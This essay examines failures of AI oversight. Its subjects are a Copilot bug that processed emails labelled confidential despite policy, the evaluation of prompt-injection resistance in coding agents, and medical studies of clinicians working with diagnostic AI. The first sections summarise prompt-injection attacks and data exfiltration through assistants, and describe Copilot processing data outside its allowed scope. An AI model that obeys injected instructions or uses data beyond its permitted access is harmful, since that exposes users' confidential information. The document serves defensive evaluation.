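Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing it. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was processing such emails anyway. Office365ITPros reports that Microsoft, in advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's acknowledgement that Copilot was summarising these messages.

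This failure involved no attacker, and Microsoft attributed it to a coding error. The software around the model supplied emails that it should have withheld, and it would have supplied the same emails to a more capable model.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Users had written the affected emails themselves, so the fault was much less serious than a leak to an outsider. But the companies had set the policy to restrict what Copilot processed, even for people who could already read the emails. For example, the fault could have broken a law firm's promise to a client that no AI system would process their correspondence, even if only the client's lawyer saw the summary. The lawyer might also paste the summary into a document without the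 original label.

The fault also weakened a defence against prompt injection, since an attacker cannot use the model to extract an email that Copilot never gives it. While the policy was failing, an attack like EchoLeak might have reached labelled emails too, although there is no evidence that anyone carried one out.

The fault could affect organisations even if their administrators had done everything correctly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that the labels and policies were in place, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected. Britain's National Health Service was among those that noticed the fault.

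Human checking worked better here than it could have against EchoLeak, because someone who had labelled an email could recognise its contents in Copilot's answer. The process was still slow, as Microsoft issued its advisory 13 days after the first customer reports and was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. An expert writing for Office365ITPros missed the fault and learned of it from a reader's comment, even though Microsoft's advisory listed the writer's own organisation as affected.

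### Why quality and productivity figures miss these failures

A developer can measure answer quality by scoring the assistant's answers to a set of questions for accuracy and completeness. If the assistant answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly but sends a private contract to a stranger while answering one of them, its accuracy is still 92%. A routine test would probably not trigger the leak, because nobody would have put a malicious email in the test mailbox.

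The confidential-email fault could even have improved the score, because an assistant that uses labelled emails has more information than one that obeys the policy and may give more complete answers. An evaluator who did not know which emails were off limits would have no reason to mark those answers down. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a similar conflict in retrieval systems generally, where retrieved documents can make answers more accurate but also give an attacker a way to introduce instructions.

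Productivity figures also don't account for data leaks. If an assistant saves each of 1,000 employees two hours a week, the total is 2,000 hours even in a week when the assistant leaks a customer's records, because the leak takes none of the employees' time when it happens. The harm may appear months later, and much of it may fall on the customer.

### Logs, audits and repeated attacks

A log of every item Copilot retrieved could have exposed the confidential-email fault quickly. The company could count the logged items that Copilot should have excluded, and any count above zero would reveal a problem without anyone having to read the emails. The company would need to check the labels independently, because a count that relied on the faulty code might miss the same items.

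EchoLeak would have been harder to find this way because the data left through a trusted Microsoft service. Investigators would have needed to connect the outgoing request to the outside email that Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, with privacy protections. These protections matter because employees' questions can be as sensitive as the files they ask about.

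Companies can also test the policy directly. Office365ITPros describes sending a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelling it confidential and asking Copilot about the project. Microsoft had already fixed the fault there, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, since it normally keeps a copy of every confidential message somebody sends. Testing every combination of five folders, three labels and four applications would take 60 checks, which software could repeat after every update.

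A permission audit checks who can open each file and removes access people do not need. If an employee can open 20,000 files but needs only 2,000, removing the unnecessary access prevents an attack through that employee's Copilot from reaching the other 18,000. The audit would also show how much a leak could expose, but it would not have detected either failure, because Copilot stayed within the user's permissions. Office365ITPros also recommends a setting that hides entire internal sites from Copilot.

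To find new leaks, testers have to try to cause them. Reddy and Gujral recommend adversarial testing before and after each release, with every successful attack added to the tests for later versions. Repeating old attacks can reveal whether a known flaw has returned, but the later Copilot leaks show that testers must also invent new attacks.

An example from coding agents shows why testers should also repeat attacks that previously failed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the automated check in Claude Code with synthetic attacks, some of which aimed to steal data. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testers who repeated only the attacks that had succeeded would have seen the improvement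 but overlooked the new gaps.

### Resistance to prompt injection in July 2026

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how well coding agents resist prompt injection. The company tested versions available on 17 July 2026 in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. An attack succeeded if it led the agent to take an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic published these results:

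| Agent | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Automated check | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without the automated check, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's automated review made a larger difference, reducing successful attacks by about 70%, but 42 of 720 attempts still succeeded.

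The absence of successful attacks is encouraging but does not establish immunity. The ten attempts at each scenario were not independent of one another. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be statistically compatible with about 4% of scenarios succeeding. The sample was not random, however. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model in use.

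Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, although it could not prepare for those particular attacks because the scenarios were withheld from it. It acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review after the test, which could change the results.

An attack with a low success rate can still matter if the attacker can easily repeat it. If each attempt had an independent 5.83% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 0.09% per attempt, the chance would be about 4% after 50 attempts and 59% after 1,000. Copies of the same email would not be independent attempts, so the attacker would need to vary them.

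These percentages cannot be applied to Copilot. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection for both coding agents and did not test the safeguards in the companies' browser products. An office assistant's risk also depends on which emails it retrieves and whether it can send data out when it displays an answer. A company choosing an office assistant would need results for the complete product, tested with realistic permissions and malicious emails in the mailbox.

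## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

A doctor using a diagnostic aid can check its output better than an employee reading Copilot's answer, who could not have seen that data was leaking. The doctor has the same scan or recording as the software and years of training in how to read it, so expert review should be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else.

Pairing doctors with diagnostic AI has so far worked in some arrangements but not in others. In a laboratory, doctors mostly failed to notice that an AI aid was getting worse. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. A Polish study found that doctors who had got used to AI did worse when it was off, but this finding is disputed.

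### A heart-sound aid that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. "Abnormal" meant a murmur or similar noise and excluded rhythm problems. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex and the listening point on the chest. Participants wore headphones, saw two visual displays of each sound and could replay it as often as they liked. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

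In fact the researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand, so they controlled how many were wrong. They divided the recordings into four blocks of ten, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds:

| Block | AI answers that were correct | False alarms | Abnormal sounds missed | Expected disagreements with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
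| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The last column is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes a doctor who would classify 80% of the recordings correctly alone and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In block 4, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Participants' average accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) reported that the aid had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Although the aid had gone from nearly always right to always wrong, average trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

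In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so participants were right exactly when they disagreed with it. Their accuracy of 58% is therefore also the rate at which they detected its errors. That is far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but random guessing would have detected half.

In the first block, participants had the opposite problem. The AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81%, so they went against a correct AI answer in at least 9% of cases.

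Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight: the doctor and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, participants working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than participants who had not yet seen its answer. Once the AI's reliability had dropped to 60%, switching it off would have helped.

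The decline was hard to notice partly because participants got no feedback on their answers. The main sign of trouble was disagreement with the AI, which for the doctor in the table would rise from about three recordings in ten to four and then five. A doctor could easily attribute that rise to harder recordings. Eight disagreements in ten should stand out, but a doctor who has read that the AI is 96% accurate may blame their own hearing.

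### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for keeping doctors independent is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Half of the participants did this by classifying the sound and rating their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and they could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording.

Schlicker and colleagues expected that making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer would help people override bad advice, but it did not. In the last block, participants who judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

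Every switch to the AI's answer in that block replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The accuracy of participants' first answers did not fall significantly over the experiment, so they could have kept up their performance by ignoring the AI. However, their confidence in those first answers fell, and did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement before the AI's.

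Judging first, a safeguard many people recommend, produced no visible benefit in this experiment. The evidence that it does harm is weak. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a simple comparison of the two averages in the last block gives a p-value of about 0.09. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only as a pattern across all four blocks (p = 0.037).

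By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, and that explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. The heart-sound aid gave only one word, with no explanation. Perhaps the order matters more when the AI gives an argument, because a clinician who has no opinion yet has little to weigh against it.

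A hospital could still benefit from collecting doctors' first answers. The 24 participants who judged first gave 240 first answers in each block. If the assumptions in the table are roughly right, their disagreements with the AI would have risen from 26% in the first block to 44% in the second. One doctor would hardly notice two more disagreements in ten, but the change would be clear across 240 answers. Schlicker and colleagues also expect that judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take some extra time.

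### How far the experiment applies to a clinic

Only 11 of the 48 "physicians" were experienced doctors. Eighteen were students, and 19 were doctors in their first years of supervised practice. Only one in six participants had used digital heart-sound recordings before. Adjusting for experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced doctors, the study could have missed a moderate advantage from experience.

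Participants also had no patient to examine, no blood pressure reading and no colleague to ask. A real doctor has more ways to discover that an answer makes no sense. But real doctors are often tired and short of time, and a real aid's accuracy is unlikely to fall from 90% to zero over 40 cases. A slow or intermittent decline would probably be harder to spot.

The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the fall. But the accuracy of the first answers held steady, which suggests that fatigue was not the main cause. The last block also changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of its result came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatched displays.

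Other studies make the general finding more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In one trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez treats these results as a warning sign rather than established fact because they come from single studies or weak designs. The review also covers a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using. In tests by outside researchers, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a problem that routine use had not revealed.

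### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The heart-sound experiment lasted one sitting, so it could not measure how months of work with an AI affect a doctor's own ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for such an effect in ordinary practice.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

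Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

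Before they had the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

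The missing adenomas may not have been the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But these numbers are too small to rule out a difference that matters.

### Objections to the Polish study

The study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that a busier schedule could have lowered detection by itself. Osmani also doubts that a doctor with 27 years of experience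 can lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is more likely.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. If crowded schedules made doctors hurry, those times would have been shorter. It is also unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all of the later patients to days without AI.

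On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI in the same months but fewer than before the clinics introduced AI. A heavier workload could have lowered detection on all days, with the AI making up part of the loss. Dependence on the AI could also have produced the same three detection rates. To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed similar clinics that had the same increase in patients but no AI.

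If dependence is the right explanation, it also affects how to read trials of colonoscopy AI. A trial in these centres that compared only days with and without AI would have reported a gain of about three percentage points, even though patients would have been slightly worse off than before the centres installed the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many published trials may have overstated the benefit in this way. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also used AI.

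### A Norwegian test of lasting skill loss

A later trial followed doctors until after they had stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors carry out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

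| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent improvement afterwards disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The trial therefore provided no evidence that these doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill. The experienced group showed no significant change in any phase.

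In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding ratio in the Polish study was 0.69. The two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result suggests that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely. A small loss remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial ran long enough that ordinary learning could have hidden some decline.

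Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. A hospital whose AI suddenly failed could still see the effect, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have been using AI until recently.

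### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that doctors and AI can do better than doctors alone comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. About 106,000 women had breast X-rays in 2021 and 2022. The trial randomly assigned half of them to the standard reading by two radiologists and half to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up, which lasted at least two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed.

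The table combines their results with the counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
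| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so almost every extra callback was justified. They also did 44% fewer readings.

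The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors found 420 cancers in one and 355 in the other. Cancers diagnosed after screening fell by only 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years of follow-up if screening had missed them. Some would have been diagnosed later, when they were harder to treat, but others might never have harmed the woman. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths.

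Many of the extra cancers appear to have been clinically important. Hernström and colleagues report that they were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise.

Similar gains have appeared in routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The women were not randomly assigned, so this is only supporting evidence.

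### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure for women in the AI group:

1. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
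3. The radiologist first read the images without the AI's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist decided whether to call the woman back, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1%, the instruction was to call her back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The heart-sound aid gave a verdict on every recording, and the participant had to decide whether to believe it. In Sweden, the AI mainly decided where a second radiologist would be most useful. It could do this well because cancers are concentrated in high-scoring examinations. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10. A radiologist still read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, so the AI could not clear anyone by itself.

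Its advice was also easier to check. A radiologist can look again at the marked spot and see whether anything there is suspicious. A doctor listening to a heart doesn't know what to listen for if the AI's only advice is "abnormal".

The radiologists read the images before seeing the marks, an order similar to the one that failed to help with heart sounds. But they could see the risk score throughout, so their first reading was not fully independent. The trial also did not compare different orders, so its success is little evidence about whether judging first works.

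The trial also did not test radiologists' skill without AI. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the same people worked in both groups. If using the AI had made them less careful without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and the AI's advantage would look too large. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials have this bias. There is no sign of it in the radiology trial, but the published comparison could not reveal it. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI did better than the AI by itself.

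### If the mammography AI failed

The most important difference may simply be that the Swedish AI worked. Nobody lowered its reliability to see whether the radiologists would notice.

By a rough calculation, a failure of the AI would probably do limited damage. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the AI's scores became random, only a tenth of women with cancer would get a second reader, and screening would miss about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000, or about 8% of the standard group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000. The calculation assumes that radiologists ignore the scores and marks. If a low score made them less careful, the loss would be larger.

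Even so, the radiologists would be unlikely to detect the failure themselves. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would miss about two more cancers than usual, and might not learn of either for a year or more.

Hospitals can catch such problems by checking the AI's outputs in bulk. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, in which the AI had no influence on anyone's care. The researchers found that data from these sites differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to reset the score at which the system flags a possible cancer.

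## Medical assistants tested alone and with people

People who ask a chatbot about a headache usually lack the training to check its answer. They are also its only source of information about the headache, so the model won't have any details they forget to mention. A radiologist who uses AI software is trained to check its answer, and both work from the same X-ray.

Two studies measured how well people perform with medical assistants. In a British trial, members of the public who used chatbots did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way, even though the same models did well alone. At a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians at first left many of an assistant's most serious warnings unresolved, but managers tracked the share left unresolved and roughly halved it. Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, so model strength alone does not explain the difference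 in results.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what they would do if this happened to them at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Participants chose one of five levels, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on a list by four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers.

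The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a user.

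| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

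The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a condition correctly. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group's success rate was below about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all those answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

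The drop from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates what users lost. One matching condition was enough to score, so longer lists had a better chance, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care, the decision that matters most to a sick person, is a fairer comparison because models and users both had to choose a single option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this decision, still a substantial lead of at least 12 percentage points over their users.

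The problem was hard to detect from users' opinions. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions.

### Where the information was lost

The table shows that the models, when tested alone, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but one came up in only about 69% of conversations with users. In at least half of the conversations that mentioned one, users left it out of their final answer.

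Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than the roughly 34% they would have got by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a gallstones conversation in which the user reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

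The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems harsh, because patients often don't know which details matter, and doctors learn to ask for them. The participants even had the symptoms written out for them. A wrong answer is also partly the chatbot's fault if it responds without first asking where it hurts.

The models also made mistakes. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. But the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, another emergency, so the first user's description should have been enough to prompt the same advice.

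Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to suggest. Another explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others corrected the model's errors. In one conversation about kidney stone pain, the model misread the symptoms at first, but the user guided it to the right answer.

The main objection to the trial is that nobody in it was ill. Real patients can feel where the pain is and have a strong reason to get the answer right, though they may be frightened or in too much pain to type carefully. The scenarios mostly covered familiar conditions, for which a web search works well, and a chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease. The trial therefore gives good evidence of a communication problem but only a rough idea of its size among real patients.

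### Why exam questions and simulated users missed the problem

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from doctors' licensing exams. Bean and colleagues compared each model's score on 236 such questions, about the conditions in their scenarios, with its users' results. The models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. Exam questions supply the relevant facts in medical language and list the possible answers, so they don't test whether a model can obtain missing information or persuade a user. Some of these comparisons rest on very few questions, with only six for tinnitus, but the overall gap is too consistent to be explained by small samples.

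Simulated users, which are language models playing the patient, did considerably better than people, although they seem a better test because they involve a conversation. A repeat of the trial used GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

The simulation barely showed which scenarios were hard for people. If it had simply overstated every score by the same amount, each extra percentage point in a scenario's simulated score would have gone with one extra point among people. For the level of care, it went with between 0.20 and 0.33 of a point, depending on the model. For the conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below one.

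The simulated users were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. One likely reason is that the same model played every patient, with the whole scenario in its instructions. The researchers told it to use simple language and invent nothing, but those instructions do not make it behave like a person who forgets to mention a stiff neck or stops reading after the first paragraph.

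Researchers still use simulated patients to test current models. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), one model plays the patient while nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and the patient model itself, take turns as the clinician. Keeping the patient the same is sensible for comparing models, because any difference must then come from the model under test, but it shows little about how a varied public would fare with any of them.

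*MedRoundsQA* (2026) cites the Oxford results as a reason to test models in simulated conversations before running studies with people. This is a reasonable first screen, because a model that cannot get the facts from a cooperative simulated patient is unlikely to get them from a vague human one. A developer can reject such a model without paying for a study with people. But passing the screen is not evidence that a model is ready for the public.

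### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The models in the Oxford trial were about two years old by late 2026, and current ones know more and reason better. But the evidence on whether people get better medical results from the current models is mostly indirect.

To reduce the first loss, models would have to get better at seeking the information they need. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on this, without human users. Newer models did better, but even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 68.1% overall. All 32 were weakest at weighing alternative diagnoses, the skill a model would use to decide what to ask next.

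In *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians questioned a simulated patient about 60 difficult cases and diagnosed 48% of them correctly. Models questioned the same patient through the same interface and averaged 27%, even though they took more turns. Because the patient was simulated, these percentages may not carry over to a clinic.

The closest recent evidence about people using AI comes from biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, but frequently scored below the models alone. Newer models may help people do better than they would without AI, but still worse than the AI alone. However, these novices had long sessions and well-defined tasks, whereas someone seeking medical advice may send only two messages.

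One of the Oxford researchers is less optimistic, writing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer chatbots for deciding how urgently patients need care suggest the same problems remain. A randomised trial whose registry entry appears on Syfrah could provide a more direct answer. It assigns members of the public to the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compares their judgements with their own first guesses, the model's answers and doctors' decisions. This design can distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in its users' results.

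### How AI Consult works

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician's work instead of the other way round. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. The officer types notes into the patient's electronic record, and an assistant called AI Consult reviews them for possible mistakes.

Penda's first version, in early 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The second version runs automatically each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its three responses:

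- Green means that the model found no problem. A tick appears and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- Red means a serious safety concern, such as missing vital signs. The clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

This design interrupts clinicians only in the cases most likely to matter, which should limit approval fatigue. Penda had to make many adjustments to get it to work. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians had no time to fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another about a section the clinician was still writing. Penda added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning would appear.

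Timing was just as important. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians between 30 January and 18 April 2025, using a procedure equivalent to random assignment within each clinic. For the other half, the software recorded its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

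Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response for any part of the record was red. When a clinician fixes a problem, the model checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If a visit stays red, the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or disagreed with it.

At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly any more problems than those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. The failure therefore occurred after the model had produced the alerts, and an accuracy test of the model would not have revealed it.

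Penda then changed both the software and the way people worked with it:

1. Staff who watched clinicians at work discovered that responses were arriving too late when many people used the system at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.
2. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, while they could still change the plan.
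3. A respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool and shared examples of alerts that had improved a patient's care.
4. Managers showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by the results.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the silent group. The comparison with the silent group makes this result convincing because it rules out a general improvement in note-taking or a change in the patients. It cannot show which of the four changes caused the drop. The clinicians with the highest rates also got worse again towards the end, so coaching did not reach everyone.

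The share of visits in which the *first* response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, but only among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. The clinicians may equally have learned what to write to get a green response. Managers encourage this when they use a measure to rank people, which is one reason to compare the measure with an independent assessment of the care.

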